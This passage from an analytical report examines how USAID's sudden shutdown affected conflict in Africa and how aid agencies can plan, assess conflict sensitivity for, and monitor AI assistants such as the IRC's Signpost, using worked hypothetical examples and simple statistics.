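The Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* repeated an earlier version of this analysis with data for the rest of 2025, then applied it to more than 700 regions. In both analyses, conflict events rose by about 5%. This is compatible with the result for all conflict in Tan and colleagues' later draft, because a true rise of 5% is hard to detect with only 44 countries.

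The post also estimates that the extra fighting killed roughly 1,000 people in 2025. Its author's colleagues had projected 500,000 to one million deaths that year from the aid cuts as a whole. If both figures are about right, violence accounted for at most one death in 500, and the loss of health care was far deadlier.

Graham found the largest effect. He chose countries, including Yemen, that depended on American aid and had at least 50 deaths from political conflict in the year before the shutdown. He registered his method before analysing the data. He mainly compared 115 provinces and districts where American aid was worth at least 2% of local income with 163 where it was worth less than 1%. In the first six months, violent events rose by about 40% in the dependent places relative to the others. The estimate is imprecise, and when Graham allowed for the possibility that violence was already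 on different trends in the two groups, the plausible range ran from almost no effect to a doubling.

| Study | Places compared | Change in conflict events | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohner and colleagues | 870 African regions | 10.6% or 12.3% more, depending on the method | Protests rose immediately, battles built up over months |
| Tan and colleagues | 44 African countries | No clear change overall, but 12% more battles | Militia attacks on civilians rose |
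| Center for Global Development | Over 700 African regions | About 5% more | The rise continued through 2025 |
| Graham | 278 provinces and districts in 17 countries | About 40% more | The rise faded after six months |

The studies examine the same event using the same database of violence, so they are not four independent tests, and averaging them would be a mistake. Graham's figure is higher at least partly because he compared places where aid mattered a lot with places where it mattered little. The other studies included many places where USAID had never been important.

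They also disagree about how long the effect lasted. Rohner's team found that it lasted the whole ten months. Graham found that it shrank as most of the surviving projects restarted, and that places with more permanent cancellations did not see a larger rise in violence. If he is right, the interruption did more to cause violence than the long-term loss of money. But he treats the evidence on cancellations cautiously, because officials chose which projects to cancel and their choices may have been related to conflict.

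### Why this does not show that aid brings peace

Even if removing aid increases violence, the studies do not show that adding aid reduces it. Uwe Sunde, one of Rohner's co-authors, says in LMU's *Canceling development aid can exacerbate conflicts* (2026) that their work does not show whether aid in itself helps prevent conflict.

Aid provides wages that people risk losing if they fight, but it also brings in things worth fighting over, such as vehicles and roads. When aid stops suddenly, these two effects may not fade at the same speed. Wages end within weeks, while the roads and the old disputes over land and power remain.

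Suppose the pull towards violence is the value of what a group could win minus the value of what its members would give up. In a hypothetical district, aid adds 12 points to what the group could win and 10 to what its members would give up, so the pull grows by 2 points.

| | Added to what a group could win | Added to what its members would lose | Net pull towards violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| While aid continues | 12 | 10 | +2 |
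| Just after a sudden cut | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Years later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this district aid made violence worse, and suddenly ending it made violence much worse for a while. A study of the first year after the cut would find a sharp rise, although the district would have been calmer if the aid had never come. Whether the cut did harm depends on whether the baseline is the violence just before it or the violence there would have been without any aid. Choosing a baseline is also a problem in designing penalties for AI agents. Older studies found that aid fed wars and new ones found that withdrawing it did, and it is quite possible that both are right.

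There is some direct evidence that livelihoods disappeared quickly. Nicolini and Sabatini used satellite images to measure light at night around 1,374 USAID project sites in Africa. After the shutdown, the light dimmed within 10 kilometres of the sites, but not detectably at 25 kilometres. This suggests a loss of local wages and trade, but it does not show that the people who lost them took up arms.

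Other explanations may also be true. Graham doubts that rebel groups could have recruited many people within weeks, and suggests that the groups saw the aid cuts as a sign that the government was weak and attacked while they had the chance. Anger may have mattered more for civilians, who can protest without being recruited by an armed group. In July 2025, people at the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya protested after agencies sharply reduced food rations, and one person died.

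Austin Wright, another of Rohner's co-authors, blames the violence more on the suddenness of the shutdown than on the withdrawal itself, according to Defense One's *USAID's abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows*. His explanation is plausible and fits Graham's finding that the effect faded. But none of these studies compared a sudden cut with a gradual one, so it remains a prediction that a gradual exit would lead to less violence.

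### How an AI service can stop

AI assistance can replace local work in the same ways. A ministry that offers teachers an AI mentor might put off hiring and training more teachers. The IRC's aprendIA would cost only about $1.4 million, or 20 cents per child, to reach the 6.9 million Nigerian children Annan hopes for. But how much money a government could free for other purposes depends on what it stops paying for, and teachers' salaries cost far more than the software.

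The low price also helps when a donor withdraws, because another donor can take over a $1.4 million service more easily than a hospital network. An AI service may therefore survive a funding cut that would close a clinic, as long as somebody still pays the staff who check its answers and keep it running.

An AI system can still fail when funding is cut for the data it depends on. USAID paid for much of the data on hunger and weather in poor countries, and its closure disrupted one of the main famine warning systems, according to Grist. Some of the disrupted systems have since returned. A forecasting model that relied on such data might have kept producing forecasts from old or incomplete inputs, which could be more dangerous than stopping altogether.

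Suppliers add another risk because they can retire a model, raise its price or leave a country. Governments can also force them to stop offering a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An aid agency using either model would have lost it for 19 days because of a decision unrelated to its work.

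Most agencies could probably have switched to another model, but they would have needed to test it before relying on it. The IRC tested its Signpost assistant for six months before using it with clients. Those results would not apply to a different model, which could make different mistakes, particularly in less common languages. An agency that switched overnight would be giving people advice from an untested system.

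One supplier can also serve many agencies, so their services could all fail on the same day. The aid research offers a rough parallel. Graham cites work by Raynee Gutting and Martin Steinwand, who found that sudden aid cuts led to less conflict in countries with more donors. Using several AI suppliers might help for the same reason, but only if their products run on different underlying models.

The findings on violence apply less easily to AI. A chatbot employs few people in the places it serves, so losing it would not wipe out a district's wages. Losing a system that approves payments or decides who gets food would be closer to the ration cuts at Kakuma. Agencies with little time for planning should start with these systems.

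### What a planned exit needs

*Structural dilemmas of PeaceTech* (2026), an article on AI in peacebuilding, calls for guarantees that services will continue and for communities to own their data. Planning for continuity means deciding, before a service starts, who will do the work when it stops.

The people affected need notice, which USAID's partners did not get. A useful notice period is at least as long as it takes to arrange a replacement. If testing a new assistant takes six months, a contract that lets the supplier leave with 30 days' notice is inadequate. Users also need to be told, in their own languages, that the service is ending and where else they can go. Even a good contract cannot guarantee notice when a government orders a supplier to stop immediately, so an agency also needs a fallback that works without the supplier.

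That fallback could be a second model that the agency has already tested, or one it can download and run on its own computers. A downloaded model keeps working if its maker withdraws it, but the agency must pay for hardware and maintenance staff. For simpler services, a phone line and a printed list of clinics may be enough. The agency should try the fallback occasionally, for example by turning the AI off for a day in one office, because an untested plan may not work.

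An agency also needs enough staff to fall back on if it loses its AI. Signpost's workers reported working about 70% faster with AI. Suppose 100 workers used to answer 1,000 questions a day and can now answer 1,700. If the agency keeps all 100 and then loses the AI, it goes back to answering 1,000. If it has cut its staff to 59, the number needed to answer 1,000 questions with AI, it can answer only about 590 without it, which is fewer than before it adopted AI.

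Keeping the workers may not be enough if they no longer know how to do the job unaided. Workers who only approve drafts may get out of practice at writing answers, and new workers may never learn. An agency could have staff answer some questions from scratch each week. This would slow the service a little, but it would show whether staff still do as well as the machine.

Software that selects aid recipients from phone records depends on recent household surveys. An agency that disbands its survey team to save money will eventually lose both the software's accuracy and its best alternative to the software.

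The agency also needs its records back in a form other software can read. When USAID closed, its database of partner contracts went offline. For an AI service, the records include past conversations, staff corrections and the test questions staff used. Without them, a successor would have to start again. After returning the records, the supplier should delete its own copies.

Deciding who should receive those records can be the hardest part. Handing a service over to a local ministry is often the best way to reverse substitution, but in a place like Syria under Assad or Rakhine State, doing so could give the authorities a list of people to punish. In such places, an agency may have to pass on the software and the staff training but destroy the names.

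## Examining a programme for likely harm before it starts

An agency makes many of the decisions that later cause harm before it has helped anyone. It chooses a language, a landlord, a data centre and a rule for who qualifies, and it can change any of these more cheaply on paper than after launch. The Do No Harm framework gives staff seven steps for checking such decisions in advance:

1. Understand the conflict.
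2. List the dividers.
3. List the connectors.
4. Map every detail of the programme.
5. Trace how each detail affects the dividers and connectors.
6. Devise alternatives to the details that do harm.
7. Test the alternatives in the same way, then redesign the programme.

A hypothetical example shows how the steps work. A town has 20,000 residents, and another 10,000 people who fled fighting in the nearby hills have settled on its edge. The army holds the town and rebels hold the hills. Most residents speak the national language, while most of the displaced people speak a minority language that soldiers associate with the rebels. A relief agency wants to offer both groups an AI assistant that tells them where to find water, clinics and cash.

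In the agency's first plan, the assistant works only in the national language, which the model handles best. A government data centre stores the conversations and users' phone numbers because the centre charges nothing. Six paid reviewers, all residents, check the answers. The assistant directs anyone who needs water to the nearest working well, and tells anyone who asks when and where the agency hands out cash.

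### The conflict and the two lists

First, staff decide which area and which conflicts to examine. CDA Collaborative Learning Projects tells them to set aside conflicts that are unlikely to turn violent. In this town, staff would examine the war and an argument over wells that has already led to a fight, but not a rivalry between two local schools.

The dividers include the wells, the two languages and the soldiers' suspicion of the newcomers. Cash is another, because only displaced people receive it, though many residents are also poor. The connectors are a weekly market, a clinic that treats everyone, and a committee of residents and displaced people that settles disputes over the wells.

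CDA wants staff to ask how they know each entry is true. For the well committee, they might find out when it last met and whether anyone obeyed its decision. In *From Principle to Practice*, a user's guide to the framework, Wallace (2015) suggests looking under five headings: systems and institutions, attitudes and actions, values and interests, experiences, and symbols and occasions. The headings are meant to help people remember items, and an item can fit under several.

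Wallace also warns against labelling a person or group as a divider or a connector. Women's groups can be either. The handbook describes a hostel in Rwanda that Hutu and Tutsi widows started together, which connected the two sides. But women's credit groups can deepen a division if all their members come from neighbourhoods on one side of a conflict. Staff therefore need to look at what a group does and with whom.

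### Mapping the details and tracing their effects

In the fourth step, staff go through the programme asking why, where, when, what, with whom, by whom and how. They also ask who each choice leaves out. The answers often reveal reasons that nobody had stated. The agency's six reviewers are all residents because the job requires a diploma. This unintentionally excludes most of the displaced people, who have no diploma because the war closed their schools.

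The fifth step compares these details with the two lists.

| First plan | Effect on dividers | Effect on connectors |
|---|---|---|
| National language only | Residents get better help than displaced people | Fewer displaced people learn about the shared clinic |
| Conversations in a government data centre | Soldiers could identify and question users | People may avoid the clinic if asking about it seems risky |
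| Only residents work as reviewers | Displaced people see the jobs go to the other group | The two groups lose a chance to work together |
| Directions to the nearest well | More people compete for residents' water | The assistant bypasses the well committee |
| Public details of cash payments | Residents are reminded that they get nothing | Robbers may target people on their way to market |

The directions to wells could cause trouble even if every answer is correct, and reviewers who checked the answers one at a time would miss the problem. Suppose the nearest well to the camp has a handpump that fills one container every two minutes, so it serves 30 people an hour. Nobody waits long when 20 residents come each hour, but if the assistant also sends 20 displaced people an hour, the queue grows by ten people an hour, and after four hours a newcomer waits 80 minutes.

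The details of cash payments raise a different problem. Wallace lists four things that thieves need: knowledge, something of value, an opportunity and impunity. An assistant that tells any caller when and where cash will be paid out gives thieves that knowledge. But people entitled to the cash need the same information, so the agency can't simply leave it out.

### What an agency's conduct tells people

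The fifth step also covers implicit ethical messages, meaning what people learn about power and worth from how an agency behaves. Besides the message that armed guards send, CDA's list includes several that apply to AI.

One message is that agencies value some lives more than others, for example when foreign staff have an evacuation plan and local staff do not. The agency in the example would send a similar message if residents could walk into its office and talk to a person while people in the camp could only talk to a machine. Another message is powerlessness. Field staff who say they cannot do anything about a programme's effects teach people that nobody has to take responsibility in difficult circumstances. They would teach the same thing by saying that the computer decided.

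An assistant can also convey suspicion in small ways, such as demanding an identity number before saying where the clinic is. If it leaves out a clinic because a rival agency runs it, people may conclude that they don't have to cooperate with anyone they dislike. Sick people may also walk further than they need to.

Wallace sorts these messages under respect, accountability, fairness and transparency. As an example of transparency, Wallace describes an unnamed organisation that published its plans and the notes of every meeting, including those with local authorities. Even its opponents came to trust it, and other groups asked it to mediate between them. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and publishing the notes of every meeting could get someone arrested in a town where soldiers suspect one group of helping rebels.

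The evidence for implicit messages is generally weaker than that for resource transfers. CDA describes them as effects that aid workers feel their conduct has, which does not measure what local people concluded. However, most of the remedies are inexpensive, and treating people with respect is worth doing even if it does not affect the war.

### Two redesigns compared

In the sixth step, staff think of as many alternatives as they can while keeping the programme's purpose. The agency comes up with two serious ones.

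The first design is a separate assistant for each group, with its own language, reviewers and list of wells. The second is a single assistant in both languages, with reviewers from both groups. The well committee decides which wells the assistant recommends, and the agency drops the diploma requirement. In both designs, the agency stores conversations outside the country without phone numbers and tells people privately about their own cash payments.

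| | Separate assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Each group uses its own | Everyone can use either |
| Wells | Each group is sent to its own | The committee spreads people among them |
| Jobs | Both groups get some, but work apart | Both groups get some, and work together |
| Main new risk | Treats the division as permanent | Gives the committee more power |
| Time to launch | Shorter | Longer |

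Separate assistants would relieve the pressure on the residents' wells, and the agency could launch them sooner because nobody would have to agree first. But the committee would lose much of its purpose. CDA warns against giving aid to groups separately on the assumption that they cannot work together, because this legitimises the attitudes that support a war.

The shared assistant works through the well committee, a connector that already exists. Wallace advises outsiders against creating new connectors, which rarely become established, so strengthening the committee is more likely to work than launching a "peace chat" for the two groups.

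The seventh step is to analyse the new design in the same way, and CDA says the first six make no sense without this step. An alternative that weakens one divider can strengthen another. Suppose the committee's chairman sells water from his own tank. Once the assistant relies on the committee, he could report a free well as broken to gain customers. The agency could reduce this risk by inspecting the wells itself every week.

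Displaced people may also be afraid to ask questions of a service whose reviewers are residents. Removing phone numbers helps, but a message that mentions a son who deserted from the army could still identify the sender. The agency could delete messages after a day, although that would make the assistant's mistakes harder to find.

Neither redesign removes the grievance over cash, because the rule that excludes poor residents belongs to a different programme. The assistant could at least explain the rule. According to Wallace, the most common complaint in places that receive aid is that nobody explains why some people were selected and others were not. An explanation might stop a rumour, but it won't satisfy a hungry family that the rule excludes.

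The shared assistant looks better as long as the committee works and soldiers leave its members alone. If the army began arresting people who spoke the minority language, the agency might have to choose separate assistants, or none. The right design depends on what staff learned in the first step, so they can't copy it from another town.

### A toolkit for technology companies

The company that supplies the model also makes decisions that affect the town, often without knowing the town exists. The toolkit *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) adapts conflict sensitivity for such companies. JustPeace Labs, which develops conflict-sensitivity tools for the technology industry, and BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, published it with funding from Google and Meta.

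Human rights due diligence means checking whether a company's work harms people's rights and acting on the results. The toolkit adds an analysis of the conflict. In the first three of the toolkit's nine steps, the company adopts a policy, trains its teams and decides which countries need closer attention. It then assesses the conflict, ranks the likely harms, acts on them and reports its progress. The last two steps, consulting affected people and working with other companies, continue throughout.

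The conflict assessment resembles the older method, but staff look for "conflict drivers" and "peace engines" instead of dividers and connectors. They ask whether one side uses the product more than the other, whether hiring favours a particular group, and what a government could do with the data it requests. Asking these questions would have revealed most of the problems in the agency's first plan.

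The toolkit is most useful where it departs from companies' tendency to give more attention to countries where they have more customers. Easterday tells companies to give market share less weight where the possible harm is grave, and to rank harms by how many people they affect, how serious and likely they are, and whether anyone could remedy them. For a large AI company, 10,000 displaced people are a negligible market, but if the army used their messages to find and kill some of them, the harm would be irreversible.

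Easterday also warns that a remedy can itself cause harm. If the agency or its supplier refuses to hand over conversations, officials may threaten the local reviewers or their families. The seventh step of Do No Harm should also reveal this risk, but only if staff remember that their own colleagues are part of the conflict.

The toolkit raises awkward questions for its funders, such as whether their algorithms could spread hate speech, so its funding is not an obvious reason to distrust it. Its larger weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company can skip the analysis or ignore the result. It also assumes that a company has legal, security and policy teams that can meet regularly about distant conflicts, which a small supplier may not have.

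### What other frameworks catch

Technology companies use human rights or ethics to think about harm more often than they use conflict sensitivity. *Comparing Guidance for Tech Companies in Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* (Easterday, Ivanhoe and Schirch, 2022) examines the strengths and weaknesses of these approaches, drawing on documents and interviews. It focuses mainly on social media, but the comparison also applies to the assistant.

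| Approach | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Soldiers' access to messages, and worse service for a minority | A growing quarrel at the well that violates nobody's rights |
| Ethics | Misuse that designers can imagine early, before any law covers it | Dangers that designers far away do not imagine |
| Conflict sensitivity | The queue, the jobs and the bypassed committee | How to compensate someone the service has harmed |

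Human rights have the firmest legal basis, and companies already know the language. Human rights also provide ways to decide what to do when two rights conflict. Ethics is more flexible and can influence a product early in its design, but companies can interpret it as they like, and some use it mainly to delay regulation. Conflict sensitivity deals best with relationships between groups, but it has no procedure for holding a company to account, and Easterday and colleagues acknowledge that its results are hard to measure.

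Human security is an approach that focuses on threats to people rather than to states. In Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, it has taken the form of regular meetings where civil society groups, officials and the military discuss dangers to civilians. Participants could raise problems with an AI service that no checklist covers, though displaced people may not speak freely in front of soldiers.

Two cases from Myanmar show what a human rights assessment can miss. The telecoms company Telenor did one before it began operating there, but did not foresee that snipers might use its mobile phone towers. Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role in the country, but critics said the assessment left out the algorithm that chooses what users see and failed to connect the platform to the long history of discrimination against the Rohingya.

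These cases are better evidence that the assessments were weak than that conflict sensitivity works better. Nobody has shown that assessors would have predicted the snipers by listing dividers and connectors. Easterday and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because JustPeace Labs was developing its own conflict-sensitivity tools.

Conflict sensitivity can also lead to bad decisions if it ignores human rights. If a displaced woman asks the assistant how to report a soldier who beat her son, an agency concerned only with keeping the town calm might remove the answer because complaints against the army cause tension. A human rights assessment would start from her right to complain. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches, as Easterday and colleagues recommend.

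### Who has used such an analysis?

Relief agencies have recently gained a more specific tool, CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, a framework funded by the British government. It came out in May 2026, and a revised version followed in August. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve wrote that the sector had no shared system for governing AI that decides who receives aid, and the framework was their answer.

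The May edition of *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) has agencies assess riskier projects twice. The first assessment comes before an agency commits to AI, and staff must be able to describe the problem without mentioning AI. This requirement is a useful addition to Do No Harm, because staff who start from a planned chatbot may never consider simpler options such as a noticeboard. A project cannot go ahead if, for example, it might exclude certain groups in ways that nobody could detect and correct.

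The second assessment comes before building or launching the system and includes five questions about conflict:

- Which groups could gain or lose, and could that cause tension?
- Could the choice of supplier, data source or host make the agency look partisan?
- Could a supplier itself be hostile, or under pressure from a state?
- Could someone intercept the data and use it for surveillance or coercion?
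- If delivering aid conflicts with neutrality, has the agency explained its choice and added safeguards?

An agency that answered these questions would find the problem with the government data centre. Separate questions about language would lead it to reject an assistant that displaced people cannot understand. But none of the five is about what still connects the groups, so an agency could answer them all carefully and still bypass the well committee. McElhinney and colleagues do tell agencies to draw on any conflict analysis they already have, which would fill this gap if the analysis is recent and staff read it.

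Finding out who has carried out such an analysis is harder. In a foreword that CDAC Network published in May 2026, two British officials were still urging agencies to start. LSE (2026) summarised the AI policies of seven humanitarian organisations and arranged their rules around Do No Harm, treating it as a general principle rather than as the seven-step analysis. In 2025, CDAC Network and its partner Valent began using AI to detect networks of fake accounts in Sudan's war, and a later review examined how far the project had carried out its plans for co-design. Designing a system with local partners can reveal a great deal about a conflict, but it does not guarantee that anyone traced the system's effects on that conflict.

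The lack of published conflict analyses is weak evidence that AI companies did none. Easterday advises companies to be careful about what they disclose, since a public report could endanger staff or look like taking sides. Without published analyses, outsiders can't check a company's claim to have done one, so it remains unclear how widely developers and agencies used conflict analysis in 2025 and 2026.

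An analysis of this kind would miss much of the AI in relief work, because staff start using commercial tools on their own. When a field officer begins using a chatbot to summarise complaints from the camp, there is no formal launch or planning meeting to prompt a review of the likely harm.

### The wrong people in the room

Even a careful analysis depends on whom the agency consults. Residents in the example named the market as a connector. Displaced women might say they avoid it because soldiers at the checkpoint harass them. If the agency spoke only to residents, it would record the market as a strength of the town without learning that these women fear going there, and might then put its help desk in the market.

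McElhinney and colleagues recommend paying people for their time and consulting them before anyone proposes AI. They also note that a system can affect people who never use it, and that organisers can easily forget these people when they invite users to a workshop. The residents waiting at the well are an example. Consultation also has risks. People who attend may face reprisals, and Easterday and colleagues cite a warning that including marginalised groups in decisions can itself cause conflict.

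The agency's own staff can be missing too. Whoever chose the data centre probably worked in procurement or IT, and may not know what a divider is. In *Reclaiming Conflict Sensitivity*, Isabella Jean (2025) argues that conflict sensitivity should cover AI and other technology, but says that most programme support staff get no training in conflict sensitivity. Jean has led more than 25 Do No Harm workshops around the world, and only one, in Kyiv in 2016, put operational and programme staff in the same session.

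### A method that few people used as designed

CDA found the full framework difficult to use in the field. Wallace reports that "very few people use it outside of a classroom or office setting". Staff said they had no time to go through it rigorously. Some felt they were filling in boxes on a form, and others felt that using it meant blaming their programme for everything that went wrong around them. Wallace gives no figures, but the admission is more credible because CDA had good reason to want its framework to succeed.

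Wallace adds that many people who said they were not using Do No Harm were using its ideas creatively. That may be true, but it is hard to check, because someone who keeps dividers and connectors in mind leaves no more of a record than someone who has forgotten them.

In 2009 CDA responded with a shorter version. Staff pick the four to six most important dividers and the same number of connectors, and note whether each is getting better or worse. At least once a week, they work out why, change something and look again. Wallace concedes that the first few rounds reveal less than one thorough use of the original version, and suggests using both.

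An agency short of time might ask a chatbot to write the lists instead. It would probably get a decent account of the war, because journalists and researchers have written about it. It would be much less likely to learn about the well committee or the chairman's water tank.

A better way to save time is to start with the decisions that an agency cannot reverse. If the assistant recommends the wrong well, the agency can correct the mistake the next morning. But the agency cannot take back a year of messages once the army has copied them, so the choice of data centre deserves the full seven steps even if no other decision gets them.

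## Detecting harm while a programme runs

An analysis before launch is a set of predictions, and some will be wrong. A front line can move, or a committee that worked well in March can stop meeting in June. To notice harm in time, an agency has to follow the conflict, the programme and the effect of each on the other. Reports to donors usually concentrate on the programme, which is what the donors paid for.

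Suppose the agency in the hypothetical town has launched its shared assistant for residents and displaced people.

### Indicators, incidents and prices

Context indicators are regular measurements of the dividers and connectors that staff identified beforehand. In the town, staff might record how long people wait at each well, whether the well committee met that week and how many traders serve both groups. These measurements are easy to collect and can give early warning, but they don't show what caused a change. Queues grow in the dry season whether or not an assistant is sending people to the wells. The indicators also cover only what staff thought to measure in advance.

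Incident data cover events such as robberies, arrests and attacks. They come from news reports, police, local organisations and other agencies, which rarely miss bombings but often fail to record threats, extortion and the harassment of women at checkpoints.

A new information service can also change how much people report. Suppose 100 violent incidents happen in a month and people report 20% of them. The service then makes reporting easier, so the share reported rises to 30%, while the number of incidents falls to 90. The number of incidents the agency records rises from 20 to 27, an increase of 35%, even though violence fell by 10%.

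Staff can track market prices by visiting the same stalls every week. They should include perishable foods, such as the eggs that rose in price in the Philippines. Staff can miss shortages if they track only prices, because a trader who has run out of eggs has no price to quote. They also need to start before the programme does, to have a baseline.

An AI service's own records are another useful source. A daily count of recommendations per well would show immediately if the assistant had sent 400 people to the same one, and the agency would not need to keep anyone's name or phone number to produce it. But the count would show only where the assistant sent people, and some of them will have gone elsewhere.

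### Complaints, monitors and interviews

Complaint lines can reveal problems that nobody predicted, but the people with the least power tend to use them least. Some have no phone, and others doubt that anyone will act. Many fear that complaining will cost them their aid. This fear is reasonable, since Rohingya families in Bangladesh lost their food rations for refusing a fingerprint scan.

Comparing the number of complaints from different groups can mislead an agency when the groups complain at different rates. Suppose an AI assistant gives bad directions to 200 residents and 400 displaced people, and 20% of the residents complain but only 5% of the displaced people do. The agency gets 40 complaints from residents and 20 from displaced people, and may conclude that residents have the bigger problem.

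Staff can estimate how many problems go unreported by privately asking a random sample of people whether they had a problem and whether they reported it. People who are afraid may still not answer honestly. A list experiment can help, because respondents say only how many statements on a list are true for them, not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, get four harmless statements. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "someone made me pay to stay on the aid list". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of people have probably had to pay. The method needs a large sample, and it cannot identify anyone who needs help.

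Agencies also hire independent monitors to visit places their own staff cannot reach. These monitors have less reason to hide failures than the partner that delivered the aid, but they still depend on the agency for their next contract and on local authorities for access. In Syria, the government had to approve each monitoring visit. Monitors who visit only distribution sites mostly learn whether aid arrived, and learn little about prices or resentment.

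Interviews with people who receive nothing are the most direct way to find spillovers. Staff have to choose these households from a map because they aren't on the list of recipients. Phone interviews are cheaper but miss many of the poorest people, and in rural Togo they would have missed two thirds of women. Some people may exaggerate their hardship hoping to get aid, and interviewers won't find families who have already left town because of the harm.

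These methods miss different things, so it helps to combine them. If waiting times, complaints and interviews all suggest a problem at the same well, the agency has good reason to look there first.

### What the Signpost test measured

In a six-month test of its Signpost assistant in four countries, the IRC monitored only the quality of individual answers. Moderators and protection officers, who specialise in clients' safety, scored the answers. By the end, 77% passed, up from 52%, and a person still reviewed every one.

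According to Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer*, the assistant searched a library of almost 30,000 articles, gave the relevant passages to a language model and checked the draft answer against 58 rules. One of its 166 standing instructions was not to harm "the user or anyone else". But a model that handles one conversation at a time cannot detect when its answers to other people have led to a long queue at a well.

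Signpost has also published how it defines its scoring criteria. A trauma-informed answer comforts people in a suitable tone, and a client-centred one is clear and addresses the person's main concern. A safe answer contains no political statements or stereotypes, protects confidentiality and refers the person to an expert when necessary. Signpost later added a fourth criterion, managing expectations, because protection officers noticed that the chatbot was giving people orders.

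The team considered accuracy but did not make it a separate criterion because it thought the others partly covered it. A kind, clear answer might therefore have passed even if it gave the wrong clinic address, and a correct answer could have failed for its tone. Despite its name, the "Safety/Do No Harm" criterion is unrelated to dividers and connectors.

The results may also be out of date. The pilot was already running in the four countries, in 11 languages, in November 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). Newer models would probably do better. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the British government's assistant improved from 76% accuracy in its earliest benchmark to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. Its scoring differs from Signpost's, so their pass rates are not comparable.

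Human review has changed too. The International Rescue Committee has piloted Signpost's AI agents in eight countries, and in some places they answer users directly. In Mexico, where a pilot began in July 2026, the AI sends a first reply to most inquiries in under ten seconds, according to Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026). People used to wait hours or sometimes days. The AI hands the most sensitive cases to a person, and it sometimes replies first and flags the conversation for later review.

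The benefit of speed is easy to believe, even though Cisco helps fund Signpost. One family facing homelessness in Mexico City found a shelter the same day. But a person who reviews an answer after it is sent can only correct it, and by then the user may have acted on it.

### How many bad answers get past a reviewer

When a person checks every answer before it goes out, the calculation is:

*bad answers that reach users = answers × share that fail × share of failures that reviewers miss*

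If 23% of 10,000 answers fail, there are 2,300 bad answers. Reviewers who catch 90% of them stop 2,070, so 230 reach users.

The 90% is an assumption and may be too generous. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles on questions about food stamps, the American food benefit. Some saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers decided which ones would be wrong.

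On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong chatbot suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that to about 19%, and even on easy questions it cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. Correct suggestions raised accuracy from 38% to 73%, so the chatbot was not a bad idea overall.

Signpost's moderators would probably catch more errors than these caseworkers did. The questions in the experiment were deliberately hard, and the caseworkers had been asked not to look anything up, while moderators can search Signpost's articles. But moderators reported working about 70% faster with the AI, and they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

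The table shows how many bad answers out of 10,000 would reach users under different assumptions.

| Failures that reviewers catch | If 23% of answers fail | If 10% of answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 100 |
| 50% | 1,150 | 500 |
| 30% | 1,610 | 700 |

A better model with careless reviewers can do more harm than a worse model with careful ones. An agency that upgrades its model could make things worse if reviewers check less carefully because they see fewer mistakes.

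An agency can test its reviewers by adding 100 deliberately wrong drafts to their queue, counting how many they stop, and blocking the rest before anyone receives them. If the agency assumed reviewers would stop 90 and they stop only 80, twice as many bad answers are reaching users as it assumed. This test is more reliable than asking reviewers whether they trust the assistant. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

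### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

A pass rate counts a cold tone and a fatal mistake as one failure each. Severe mistakes should be much rarer, so an agency might run 1,000 tests and find none. But this doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 tests in a row without a severe failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

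*(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000*

The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works for any large number of clean tests.

Signpost's human moderators have given one-to-one guidance to nearly 591,000 people. If an AI gave each of them one answer and failed at the upper limit of three in 1,000, there would be about 1,770 severe failures. The true number could be zero, but there have been too few tests to tell. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests without a severe failure.

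The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the questions people ask, in the languages they use. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* gives examples of what English tests can miss. In a case about a political refugee, an answer in Farsi advised contacting the Iranian embassy, which could expose the person to the government they had fled. In another case, an undocumented person described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. The model suggested herbal remedies every time the question was not in English, while in English it sometimes refused and warned that the symptoms were serious.

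If an agency divides 1,000 tests evenly among 11 languages, each language gets about 91, and the limit for each is roughly 3 in 100. Each language still needs its own tests. *MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) evaluated machine translation for asylum seekers in Belgian reception centres, found large differences between languages, and judged the Tigrinya translations too poor to use.

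An agency that cannot afford 300,000 tests can focus most of its tests on the most dangerous situations, such as deportation, violence at home and medical emergencies. These tests are more likely to reveal the failures that matter most, though they will not measure the failure rate for ordinary questions. Staff can also phone a random sample of users a week after they receive advice and ask what they did with it. Staff should not wait for complaints, because a refugee who went to the wrong embassy may not be free to make one.

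### Why some harms need a comparison

An expert can read an answer and see that it is wrong, but nobody can see from a longer queue what made it longer. Comparing the assistant's users with their neighbours doesn't help either, because both stand in the same queue. The agency has to compare whole places:

*effect = change in places with the assistant − change in places still waiting for it*

Suppose the average wait for water rises from 20 minutes to 45 in districts with the assistant, and from 20 to 35 in districts without it. The dry season probably explains the 15 minutes common to both, and the assistant probably accounts for the other 10. An agency that looked only at its own districts would blame the assistant for all 25.

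A staggered rollout creates this comparison without permanently denying anyone the service. An agency that wants to cover 24 districts can seldom start everywhere at once, so it can let chance decide the order. A feasible version would go like this:

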